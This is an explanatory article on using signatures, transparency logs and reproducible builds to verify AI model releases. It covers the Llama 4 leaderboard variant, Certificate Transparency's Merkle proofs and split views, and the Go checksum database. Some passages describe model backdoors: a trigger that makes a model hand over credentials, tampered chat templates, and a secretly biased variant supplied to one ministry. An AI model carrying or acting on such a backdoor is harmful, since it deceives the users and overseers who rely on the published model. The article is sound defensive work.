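# Transparency logs and reproducible builds for AI model releases

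## What it means for a released model to match the published one

People who download a program usually trust that the file they receive is the one its publisher announced. Transparency logs and reproducible builds help them check. A transparency log is a public list of releases that its operator can add to but cannot quietly edit. A reproducible build is a procedure for making a program from its source code that gives an identical file each time, no matter who repeats it. These methods come from ordinary software and website certificates. AI developers now publish models in much the same way as programs, but they also sell access to models that nobody outside the company can download. How well the methods work in either case depends on what it means for a model to match its announcement.

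On 5 April 2025 Meta released for download Llama 4 Maverick, a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to questions), but advertised a score earned by a different version. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gave a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard on which visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. That score belonged to "an experimental chat version". Three days later LMArena confirmed, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version had ranked second. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April.

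The drop in rank exaggerates the gap, because neighbouring models on the leaderboard often have very similar scores. Meta had not entirely hidden the difference, since the ranked model's name included "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the leaderboard had no specific rule against customized versions. But readers had no notice that the result came from a different model than the free one.

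Other entries could have had the same fault. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before the Llama 4 release, and found no guarantee that a ranked version matched the publicly available one. Several of them work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the same leaderboard. The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer who wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena delists a model if the two turn out to differ. The policy names no technical means of checking this, and voters see only the models' answers, so they have no files to compare.

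### The files in a release

A published model is a folder of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion weights, which take up some 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. The other files are much smaller, but the model is of little use without them. The tokenizer cuts text into short pieces and gives each piece a number, because the model computes only with numbers. The configuration records the shape of the network, such as how many layers it has. The chat template specifies how software formats a conversation for the model, including the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In Xenova's copies of Llama 4's small files, posted as *llama4-tokenizer*, the main tokenizer file takes 21.4 megabytes and the chat template about 5 kilobytes.

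A fault in even a very small file can degrade the whole model. Hugging Face's guide *Chat Templates* warns that using a different conversation format from the one used in training usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation". An attacker could therefore tamper with a model by editing its 5-kilobyte chat template and leaving all 800 gigabytes of weights unchanged, and a check that covered only the weights would miss the edit.

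Many users cannot run a model as large as Maverick, so third parties also publish quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Unsloth's *Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct-GGUF* includes one that takes 128 gigabytes, roughly a sixth of the original. It has Maverick's name, but its weight files share almost no bytes with the original's.

### Hashes and signatures

Comparing two 800-gigabyte files byte by byte is impractical when they are stored on different continents, so people compare their hashes instead. A hash, also called a digest, is a short, fixed-length value that a public formula computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. Under the common formula SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The full hash is 64 characters long whether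 the input is one word or an entire model, so a publisher can print it on a web page, and anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

A hash comparison detects any change to a model, however small, but doesn't show whether the change matters. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off) by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A change that small alters the hash as completely as swapping in a different model would, but so does making a legitimate quantized copy.

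A second weakness is that whoever can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys. The publisher uses a secret private key to compute a signature over the data, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key. If a laboratory signs the hash of its model, a downloader who has the laboratory's public key can detect a swapped file even on a website that an attacker controls.

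A model is made up of many files, so the signature has to bind them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists every file in the release with its hash and signs the list as a whole. If an attacker edits the chat template, its hash no longer matches the list, and if the attacker also edits the list to match, the signature fails. NVIDIA signs its model versions in this format.

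### Open-weight models, closed models and the serving stack

All this assumes that the user has the model's files. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Maverick. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on the computers of its developer or of companies the developer has chosen, and outsiders can use it only through a service. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, compared models to helpers. You take an open-weight one home, while a company controls your dealings with a closed one. Customers of a closed model receive only its answers, so they can't hash its weights and look up the result in a list of releases.

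Even when a model is open-weight, many people use it through a company that hosts it and never handle the files. They interact with a serving stack, which is everything that turns a request into an answer. It consists of the weights, the inference software that runs them, the system prompt (any standing instructions the operator adds to each conversation), the routing that decides which machine or model takes a request, the filters on inputs and outputs, and various settings.

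Hosts can run the same released model quite differently, as happened within days of Llama 4's release. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, observed that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies, was sending Llama 4 traffic to three hosts. Meta had advertised that the smaller model, Scout, could take in 10 million tokens (the pieces a tokenizer cuts text into) at once, but two of the hosts capped it at 128,000 and the third at 328,000. When users complained of uneven quality, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed this to hosts that had not yet got their software right, The Decoder reported. His explanation is plausible, but it also suited Meta, and users could not test it. A customer who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the cause is a bug in the host's software, a quantized copy of the model, or the model itself.

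### Four separate questions

"Is this the real model?" thus breaks up into several questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Name | Question | What can answer it | A case where the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Did the named publisher release this file? | A digital signature | An impostor uploads a model under a name that resembles Meta's |
| Same file | Did everyone get the same file? | A transparency log | A developer signs one version for the public and another for a single customer |
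| Origin | Does the file come from its stated inputs? | An independent rebuild | A developer trains on data that it leaves out of its published description |
| Running | Is this file the one that is running? | Attestation by the machine's hardware, or a cryptographic proof about the answer | A host advertises the full model and serves a quantized copy |

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. If a developer signs two different versions and gives them to different customers, both signatures are valid, so each customer can confirm the publisher even though their files differ. Origin is also a separate question, because, as Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) points out, a publisher's identity establishes who released an artifact but not necessarily everything that went into it. The Maverick affair falls under the running question. Nobody forged or altered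 a file, but the model that answered the voters was different from the one released.

None of the four is about whether the model is safe. A developer could sign a model, log it, let others rebuild it and serve it faithfully, and the model could still give dangerous advice or carry a flaw that its makers never noticed. Google (2025), in arguing for signing, says the guarantee holds if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. A safety test, in turn, applies to one particular file in one particular stack, and it protects users only if they get that file and something close to that stack. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a joint paper that Help Net Security summarised, advise companies to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves, because testing cannot establish what the artifact is.

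### Who might cause a mismatch

Most mismatches are probably accidents or shortcuts. The deliberate ones differ according to how much of the release process the culprit controls.

A site that hosts a model for download could replace the publisher's files. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, consider this easy for a malicious site to do. Users can detect the replacement by checking the files' signature against the right publisher's key. They need the right key because impostors have already uploaded models to Hugging Face under names that imitate well-known organisations, and an impostor can sign its own files.

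Meiklejohn and colleagues recount that researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. Such a token can let a stranger upload files under its owner's name. If the owner keeps the signing key separately from the token, the false upload will lack a valid signature. A thief who also steals the signing key will pass the publisher check, and the fraud will be discovered only if the owner learns of a signature it never made.

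An insider can also tamper with a model before the company signs it. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a model's training. If nobody notices such sabotage, the company signs the damaged model in good faith, and every later check against that signature passes.

Resellers and hosting companies have a simpler motive, which is to save money by running a smaller copy of the model. A customer who pays for the full model will seldom notice the difference in any single answer. These companies do not need to forge a signature, because their customers never see the files.

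The last two cases, the developer's own leadership and a government that compels the developer, are the hardest. The leadership controls the signing keys, the training machines, the servers and the public announcements. A government with legal power over the company can use all of these, and may be able to forbid staff from talking about it. A signature doesn't protect against either of them, because a signature made under orders is still genuine. Outsiders would need evidence that the developer cannot rewrite afterwards. A public log can supply some of this evidence if users' software refuses to load any version without a log entry. The special version must then either appear in the log, where others can see it, or fail to load.

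### Why a secret variant would matter for power

Suppose a ministry uses a model to summarise case files, and the head of the company that developed it arranges for only the ministry to receive a version that plays down evidence against a political ally. Journalists, academics and safety testers examine the public version and find nothing wrong. Their reports are accurate but don't apply to the ministry's version. If everyone received the altered version, one of millions of users might notice the change. The ministry's staff are less likely to notice because they have no other copy to compare with theirs.

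Widespread favouritism in a government office used to require the cooperation of many clerks, any of whom might refuse or talk to a newspaper. If a model handles the cases, one alteration can bias every decision, and the few people who made the change may be the only ones who know. The same risk applies to a model that writes software for a rival company or advises an opposition party.

Users may not notice a model's odd behaviour if it rarely shows. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba using a public dataset and one rented graphics processor. Help Net Security reports that the model handed over a project's credentials once it met its trigger, and that the researchers thought almost nothing a typical company runs would have caught it. The demonstration shows that ordinary use is a poor way to detect tampering, but the model was fairly small,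 so it does not establish that anyone could hide something as subtle as a political bias in a large one. An easier method than retraining is to add a line to the system prompt for one customer, which no check on the weights would reveal.

Open weights remove part of the problem. More than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models. The copy that Microsoft posted argues that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them leaves critical technology in few hands. Several signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but the point about detection holds regardless, because a ministry that downloads an open-weight model can hash the files and compare the hashes with everyone else's. If it uses the same model through a hosting company, it has to trust the host.

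## How a transparency log works

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model can compare its hash with everyone else's only if it can look up the other hashes. It cannot rely on the publisher's website for this, because the publisher may be the party under suspicion. A transparency log gives it another place to look. Engineers first built such logs on a large scale for website certificates, after a break-in at a Dutch company in 2011.

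### The break-in at DigiNotar

A website certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name, such as google.com. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and every browser comes with a list of the authorities it accepts. In general, any authority on that list can vouch for any domain, so an intruder who takes over one authority can impersonate almost any website.

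DigiNotar was one of these authorities. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's report on the break-in for the Dutch government, traced the intruder's entry to 17 June 2011 and the first rogue certificate to 10 July. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates and could not rule out more. An attacker used one of them, issued for Google's domains, to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, but it missed this one. It came to light on 28 August, seven weeks after the first forgery, when somebody posted it publicly.

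DigiNotar kept its records of issued certificates on the same servers that issued them, and the intruder deleted or altered some of those records. Investigators could therefore learn a little from a suspicious entry, but they could not conclude anything from a missing one. Google, whose name was on the certificate, had no records to check.

Three Google engineers began work on a remedy that year. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) described public logs to which authorities would submit every certificate they issued. Anyone could read the logs, and browsers would eventually refuse any certificate that was not in one. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the design as RFC 6962. The logs would be of little use if people had to trust their operators, so the engineers stored the entries in a Merkle tree, a tree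 of hashes that Ralph Merkle patented in 1979.

### A tree of hashes

Suppose a log holds eight entries. In Certificate Transparency each entry is a certificate, but the method works for any data, including the hash of a model. The log's software hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8. It then joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h12, and does the same for the other pairs. It repeats this with the new hashes until only one remains, called the root.

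```
                         root
                 /                 \
            h1234                   h5678
           /     \                 /     \
        h12       h34           h56       h78
       /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
      h1   h2   h3   h4       h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The digits in each name show which entries the hash covers. If someone changes one letter of entry 3, h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the root. Nobody can feasibly find a different list of entries with the same root. The root is therefore a commitment to the whole list, meaning a published value that fixes data now and lets people check the data against that value later. The root is 32 bytes long however many entries the log holds.

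Laurie and colleagues also add a single byte to the start of each hash's input. If H is SHA-256 and ‖ means joining end to end, the hash of an entry is H(0 ‖ entry) and the hash of a pair is H(1 ‖ left ‖ right), where 0 and 1 are single bytes. Without those bytes, somebody could join h12 and h34, present the result as a single entry, and get h1234 as its hash, so the same root would fit two different lists.

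The number of entries does not have to be a power of two. At each split, the left branch covers the largest power of two smaller than the number of entries being split. When this log had only six entries, its left branch covered entries 1 to 4 and its right branch covered entries 5 and 6, so its root was H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56).

At regular intervals the operator publishes a signed tree head, which consists of the root, the number of entries, the time and the operator's signature over all three. The signature prevents the operator from later disowning the root. Laurie and colleagues require a fresh head at least once in every fixed period. If no entries have arrived, the operator signs the same root again with a new time, so a reader who receives an old head can tell it is out of date.

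### Proving that an entry is in the log

A reader who has the signed tree head and a copy of entry 3 could check that the entry is in the log by downloading all eight entries and rebuilding the tree. An inclusion proof makes this unnecessary. It consists of the three hashes h4, h12 and h5678, and the reader uses them as follows:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
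4. Combine h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the root in the signed head.

The reader does not have to trust whoever supplied the three hashes. To pass off a false entry 3, the operator would have to find other values that still combine to the signed root, which means finding two different inputs with the same hash.

Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof takes four hashes in a log of 16 entries and about 30 in a log of a billion, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes. Real logs have roughly a billion entries. *Certificate Transparency Search*, a ctlogs.dev page run by a company that sells access to log data, lists 127.4 billion entries in 199 active and archived logs, an average of about 640 million each.

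### Proving that the log only grew

Suppose the reader saved the signed head when the log had six entries, and now sees a head for eight. The operator must show that the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order. The consistency proof again takes three hashes: h1234, h56 and h78. The reader uses them to rebuild both roots.

| Root | How the reader rebuilds it | What it must match |
|---|---|---|
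| Old, 6 entries | Combine h1234 with h56 | The root in the saved head |
| New, 8 entries | Combine h56 with h78 to get h5678, then combine h1234 with h5678 | The root in the latest head |

This works because h1234 and h56 appear in both calculations. If the operator secretly replaced entry 2, h1234 would change. Sending the new value would make the reader's old root come out wrong, and sending the original value would make the new root come out wrong.

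The number of hashes in the proof depends on where the old log ended. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, growth from three entries to seven takes four hashes, because the third entry was unpaired at the end of the old tree but is paired with the fourth in the new one. The number of hashes never exceeds the height of the tree by more than one, so a proof for a billion entries still fits within a kilobyte.

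### The signed promise to include a certificate

When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log's server immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, so the authority does not have to wait for the next tree head. The timestamp is the operator's signed promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay, which is normally 24 hours in logs of the original design. The website sends the timestamp to each visitor along with the certificate, and the visitor's browser checks the operator's signature without contacting the log.

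Most certificates contain their timestamps, so a certificate can't be finished until the log issues a timestamp, and the log can't issue a timestamp until it receives a submission. The authority gets around this by first submitting a precertificate, which has the same contents plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. Laurie and colleagues treat wrongly issuing a precertificate as equal to wrongly issuing a certificate, so an authority can't excuse the error by calling the precertificate a draft.

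A timestamp is weaker evidence than an inclusion proof because the operator might break its promise to add the entry to the log. Someone has to check later by requesting an inclusion proof against a tree head signed after the delay has run out. If the operator cannot supply one, the timestamp is evidence that it broke the promise. Until the delay runs out, an attacker can use a false certificate that outsiders cannot yet see in the log.

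The check raises a privacy problem, because a browser that asked a log for proof about one certificate would reveal which site its user was visiting. Laurie and colleagues suggested that browsers ask a trusted third party instead, or request a batch of proofs from around the same time.

### What the proofs do not prevent

The proofs show that an entry is in the log and has stayed there, but not that it is legitimate. Log operators check that a submitted certificate traces back to a certificate authority on their list, which keeps out spam and shows who is responsible for a bad certificate. They do not check whether the domain's owner authorized the certificate. A log of AI models would likewise accept the hash of a backdoored model.

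A log also does little good if nobody reads it. In autumn 2026 attackers hijacked the registries behind three country domains, Ghana's .gh, Sierra Leone's .sl and American Samoa's .as. According to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*, a search of the logs turned up 32 certificates that the rightful domain owners had not authorized. The logs had not stopped certificate authorities from issuing them, but they let people find them afterwards. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes how the browser's security team blocked the unauthorized certificates and used the logs to find and block others issued in other organisations' names. The team also urged domain owners to watch the logs for all their domains.

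The third gap is the split view, an attack in which a log's operator shows different contents to different people. Suppose a developer gives a ministry an altered model with the operator's help. The log has seven entries. The operator adds the announced model as the eighth entry in the tree it shows the public and the altered model as the eighth entry in the tree it shows the ministry, then signs both heads. The ministry asks for an inclusion proof and gets a valid one. It then asks for a consistency proof from the seven-entry head it saved last week, and that is also valid because both trees extend the same seven entries. The ministry can't discover the public version from the data it has received.

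The operator risks being caught, however, because two signed heads for eight entries with different roots prove that it cheated, and anyone who holds both can publish them. The operator must also keep showing the ministry the false branch, because no consistency proof can connect the two branches. The ministry would discover the deception if it received and checked even one later head from the public branch.

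### Monitors, gossip and witnesses

A monitor reads a log and looks for entries that should not be there. It downloads each new entry, rebuilds the root and compares it with the signed head. Running a full monitor takes a lot of storage. Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate sells a monitoring service, keeps the contents of every certificate log in a 51-terabyte database.

Domain owners can rely on monitoring services, but they have to sign up. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring*, the help page for the alert service run by Cloudflare, a large web company, states that alerts are off by default. An owner who gets an alert about a false certificate still has to persuade the authority that issued it to revoke it, because no one else can. Cloudflare also suggests asking browser makers to block the site.

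*How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes Google's monitor, which checks in near real time whether each log is available, includes the certificates it should and remains consistent. Google's engineers aim to respond to any problem within 24 hours. Monitoring of certificate logs is thus well established in 2026, although much of it depends on a few companies.

A monitor cannot detect a split view by itself if the operator shows it only the public branch. Laurie and colleagues proposed that everyone who uses a log should gossip, meaning exchange the signed heads they had received, so that someone would eventually see two conflicting heads. They left the details to a later document, and browser makers chose a more centralised approach. Chrome at first required every certificate to be in at least one log run by Google, so that no certificate could depend entirely on outside operators.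 Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, reported that Google began auditing timestamps received by Chrome in March 2021 and dropped this rule from April 2022. The audits check whether logs included certificates as promised, but outsiders have to trust Google to carry them out and report what it finds.

Witnesses address the split view more directly. A witness is an independent party that stores the last head it saw from a log. When the operator produces a new head, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the old head and the new one, and countersigns the new head only if the proof succeeds. It only needs to store one head per log and check a proof of less than a kilobyte, so it takes far fewer resources to run than a monitor. Users' software can then refuse any head that lacks enough countersignatures.

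The software has to require signatures from more than half of the witnesses. Suppose there are five witnesses and the software accepts any two signatures. The operator could show the public branch to two witnesses and the false branch to two others, and all four would countersign in good faith. If the software requires three signatures, any two groups of three share at least one witness. That witness would have to countersign both branches, and an honest one would refuse. Witnesses don't read the entries, so a witnessed log still needs monitors.

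Witnesses are not yet part of the normal check on web certificates. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, which sets out what a certificate needs to work in the browser, does not require countersigned heads. It instead requires timestamps from at least two separate operators, which makes a split view harder to carry out because both operators would have to take part. Google also tests that each log is "append-only and consistent from every point of view", according to its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*. The company reserves the right to remove a log from Chrome at any time and for any reason.

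### Why authorities log their certificates

An attacker with a false certificate would rather keep it out of the logs, so browser makers began to refuse unlogged certificates. Chrome began in 2015 with Extended Validation certificates, for which authorities check the applicant's identity more thoroughly. After Symantec, then a major authority, was found to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, Chrome required logging for all new Symantec certificates from June 2016. Since April 2018 it has required logging for new certificates from all authorities. Apple also enforces logging, and Firefox began to do so on desktop computers in February 2025 and on Android that November.

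Chrome now requires two timestamps from different logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and three for a longer one. If these rules had existed in 2011, browsers that enforced logging would have rejected the false Google certificate from the DigiNotar intrusion unless it had timestamps. Getting those timestamps would have put the certificate in public logs within about a day, where Google could have found it. The attack could still have worked for a short time, but probably not for weeks.

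The penalty takes effect quickly even when the cause is an innocent mistake. In December 2025 one authority started using a log that some versions of Chrome did not yet recognise. A customer got Chrome's error message within 20 minutes, and the authority stopped using the log less than an hour after that, according to its incident report to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

Until recently, Chrome's rules allowed an authority to issue an unlogged certificate, although the certificate would not work in the browser. DigiCert (2026), a large authority, told its customers that Google now requires authorities to log all public certificates by 15 June 2026. DigiCert said it would start two weeks early and include even its test certificates.

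Enforcement has gaps. Chrome stops checking timestamps if it hasn't received a fresh list of approved logs for 70 days, because an old list might cause it to reject certificates that rely on newer logs. Much other software never checks timestamps, which matters when someone steals or guesses an authority's key. In October 2026 a researcher showed that eight certificates from the Indian authority eMudhra, each of which could be used to issue others, had private keys with only three to eight bits of randomness, so an attacker would have to try at most 256 possibilities for each key. Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026) reported that the logs showed no sign of malicious certificates, but cautioned that this did not rule out misuse. An attacker targeting an old phone or smart-home device that ignores the logs would have had no reason to submit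 a forged certificate to one.

### When logs fail

Log operators have broken the rules fairly often. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which forced the log to close.

| What went wrong | Cases | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate with a timestamp never entered the tree | 6 | 6 |
| A certificate entered the tree after the maximum merge delay | 5 | 0 |
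| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The operator signed tree heads that contradict each other | 4 | 4 |
| Data loss | 1 | 1 |
| An inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Theft or exposure of the signing key | 1 | 1 |

A split view would leave the same kind of contradictory heads, but Ayer does not list a deliberate fork among the causes. He traces six failures to asynchronous merging, in which the server issues a timestamp before adding the certificate to the tree. If something goes wrong in between, the operator has signed a promise it can't keep. He suspects the same cause in four unexplained cases. Another six failures came from an unsuitable way of storing data, and one from a security breach.

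He attributes two failures to cosmic rays, particles from space that occasionally flip a single bit in a computer's memory. One flipped bit can end a log. If the bit is in the hash of an entry, and the operator signs a root computed from that hash, the signed root won't match any genuine list of entries. The operator can't withdraw the signature or find an entry that produces the damaged hash.

In a separate article, Ayer argued that commentators were wrong to worry about the fragility of a system so important to the web, and the browsers' rules support him. Each certificate has timestamps from at least two logs, and Chrome still counts those from a retired log if another of the certificate's logs is in good standing. Website visitors therefore notice nothing when one log closes. This protection would weaken if several logs closed together. According to the security newsletter Feisty Duck,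 five organisations ran the logs that held most of the world's certificates, and the operators struggled constantly with databases, storage and outages.

### The move to tiled logs

Most of these problems arise because the original logs need a server to answer each reader's request from a large database. Operators have therefore been moving to tiled logs, which split the tree into many small files called tiles. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains this change at Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that also runs logs. Each tile holds 256 hashes from one level of the tree, or 256 certificates. A full tile never changes, so an ordinary web server can deliver it, and readers compute the proofs themselves.

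The mathematics of the tree is the same as before. Each tile holds 256 hashes and spans eight levels of the tree, so a reader needs at most four tiles to prove that an entry is included in a log of a billion. At 8 kilobytes a tile, the reader downloads up to 32 kilobytes, compared with less than one kilobyte for a proof that a server has prepared, but the operator's computers have much less to do.

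The new design also addresses asynchronous merging. A timestamp from a tiled log must include the certificate's position in the log, so the server has to assign that position before it replies. Chrome limits the merge delay of tiled logs to one minute, compared with 24 hours for older logs, which shortens the time a false certificate can stay hidden.

Google introduced the change in stages. DeBlasio (2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*) announced that from March 2025 Chrome would accept timestamps from tiled logs if at least one other timestamp came from a log of the original kind. He warned that monitors unable to read the new format might miss certificates. In November, DeBlasio (2025, *Discussion*) proposed dropping the condition, since three operators already had approved tiled logs and many of the main monitors could read them. Chrome's current policy no longer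 contains the condition. Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its original logs at the end of November 2025 and scheduled their shutdown for 28 February 2026.

MerkleMap, a company that runs a certificate search service, objects to the tiled design in *Static Certificate Transparency* because a reader can no longer give a log a certificate's hash and ask for its inclusion proof. The position in each timestamp largely makes up for this, because a reader can use it to fetch the right tiles. The company's stronger complaint is that Google used Chrome's market share to push the design through and bypassed the standards bodies. Monitors had to adapt or lose sight of certificates, but some prefer the new design. In the discussion of Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026), John Schanck reported that Mozilla's system for tracking revoked certificates follows tiled logs much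 more easily, and he wanted certificate authorities to use them more.

Tiled logs have also had failures. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that one closed about two weeks after its launch because a software bug had put wrong data into the tree at two entries out of more than four million. In August 2025, Ayer noticed that Cloudflare's new logs had left out part of the supporting data for some certificates, and *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) confirmed the fault. The tree's hashes did not cover the missing data, so Cloudflare could plan to fill it in without contradicting any head it had signed.

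Google now intends to build the tree into the certificate itself, because signatures that can withstand future quantum computers are much larger than today's, and a certificate with its timestamps contains several of them. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a programme to address this, alongside a new working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force. In a Merkle tree certificate, the authority signs one tree head that covers many certificates, and each website sends its visitors a short inclusion proof. SecurityBrief reported that Google would invite experienced log operators to help start the system, and would later open a separate list of authorities for Chrome that accepts only these certificates. An authority on that list could not issue a working certificate and keep it out of the tree, because the inclusion proof is part of the certificate.

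## Logs for software releases: binary transparency and Sigstore

Certificate logs are useful because every certificate names a domain, and the domain's owner knows which certificates it ordered. A program has no comparable owner outside its publisher. If a log lists a hash under the name of a phone maker's operating system, only the phone maker knows whether the file behind it is the update it meant to release or an altered one.

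In binary transparency, the practice of logging programs, the publisher searches the log for entries in its name that it did not make, because such an entry suggests that somebody has taken over its signing key or account. Everybody else checks that the file they received is in the log. Neither check catches a publisher that deliberately makes a special version for one customer. Outsiders can detect that only if the extra entry looks out of place, which depends on what the log records.

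### The Go checksum database

Programs written in Go, a language developed at Google, often use modules, which are packages of other people's code downloaded from many different sites. Each Go project keeps a file called go.sum that lists the hash of every module it uses. If a site later serves different code under the same version number, the hash doesn't match and the build stops. But the file gave no protection on the first download, when the project had no hash to compare the code with.

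*Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) describes a public log designed to fill this gap. It defines a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads". Because that definition does not depend on who wrote the code, authors need no signing keys. Google runs the log, called the checksum database. Each entry holds a module's name, version number and hashes. The first time anyone asks for a new version, the database fetches the module and records its hashes. Everyone who asks later gets the same hashes.

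The go command, the program that downloads and builds Go code, has checked the database by default since version 1.13, according to the Go team. It does so in four steps:

1. When a programmer adds or upgrades a module, the command downloads the code and computes its hash.
2. It asks the database for the module's entry, and receives the recorded hash, the entry's position and a signed tree head.
3. It verifies that the entry is in the log, and that the log extends the last head saved on that computer.
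4. If everything agrees, it writes the hash into go.sum. Later builds use that file and do not contact the database.

If the hashes differ, the command rejects the module. It also stops if the database does not respond, because otherwise an attacker could block the connection and pass off any code as genuine. The build also fails if two tree heads conflict. Users can switch the check off, and companies need to do so for private modules because a query would send the module's name to Google.

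Cox and Valsorda considered simpler designs. A single trusted server could sign each hash, but an intruder could use the server to sign a false hash and show it only to the victim. Several organisations could run such servers, with users accepting the majority's answer. That would cost more, and an attacker who quietly took over three of five servers would still leave no public trace. With a log, an intruder has to either put the false entry where everyone can read it or keep showing the victim a different version of the log, called a split view or fork.

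The database's designers also tried to make a fork hard to maintain. Programmers can reach the database through a proxy, a server that stores copies of modules and that any organisation can run. An attacker then has to recognise the victim behind the proxy at every request. In the original certificate logs, an operator could have shown its victims only heads with an even number of entries, and everyone else only odd ones, then identified the victims when they later requested a proof. This does not work when readers request complete tiles, because those requests do not reveal which head the reader holds.

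Outsiders also audit the database. Andrew Ayer, who also monitors certificate logs, has run an auditor called Source Spotter since 2020. According to his agwa.name post *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025), it looks for inconsistent heads and for any version with more than one hash. Because the log ties each hash to a name and a version, a second hash for the same version is enough to signal a problem. The log also lists the Go tools, including one version that Google released by mistake and cannot remove.

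Source Spotter does not check whether code is malicious, and a malicious module can go unnoticed in the log for years. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes an imitation of BoltDB, a database module on which 8,367 other packages depend. An attacker published the imitation, which contained a backdoor, under a nearly identical name in November 2021. Once Google's proxy had stored a copy, the attacker replaced the source code on GitHub with a harmless version. People who reviewed the module on GitHub saw clean code, while the go command kept installing the backdoored copy. Nobody reported the backdoor for more than three years.

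Boychenko described this as an abuse of the proxy's permanent storage, though he still thought permanence a net benefit. Valsorda, in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, instead blamed GitHub's web pages, which show code that nobody has checked against the log. Valsorda's account seems better, because the database did what its designers promised. Everyone who asked for the module got the same file, but the reviewers were reading a different one. Safety testers could make the same mistake with a model if they download it from somewhere other than where its users do.

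Two flaws in the automatic check became public in 2026. Coopersmith (2026), in *Go 1.26.3 and Go 1.25.10 are released with 11 security fixes*, relayed the Go team's warning that a proxy could return an empty answer, or an entry for an unrelated module, and the go command would treat the download as verified. The proxy could not alter a hash that the database had signed. In August, OSV's *GO-2026-6179* (2026), an entry in a public list of software flaws, described a way for a proxy to forge up to two tiles and get altered code past the check. Valsorda was credited with reporting it.

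Only an attacker who controlled the victim's proxy could exploit either flaw, and neither notice mentions a real attack. But the database exists so that nobody has to trust a proxy. An attack would have left a false hash in the victim's go.sum file but no sign in the public log. A corrected version of the command could expose the false hash by regenerating the file.

### Google's logs for Pixel phones and Android

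When an Android phone starts, a feature called Android Verified Boot checks the hash of the operating system's code and the signature on it. A thief who had stolen Google's key could sign an altered system that passes this check. In 2021, Google announced a log of its Pixel phones' system images (files that each hold a phone's whole operating system) to make such a theft detectable.

Google's reference page, *Pixel Binary Transparency*, describes a log that covers the Pixel 6 and later models. Each entry has two lines, one with the build fingerprint, which is a readable name for that version of the system, and one with a hash of the data that Verified Boot uses. Google adds an entry when it releases an image, separately from signing it, so an attacker needs more than the signing key to get an altered image past both the signature check and the log check.

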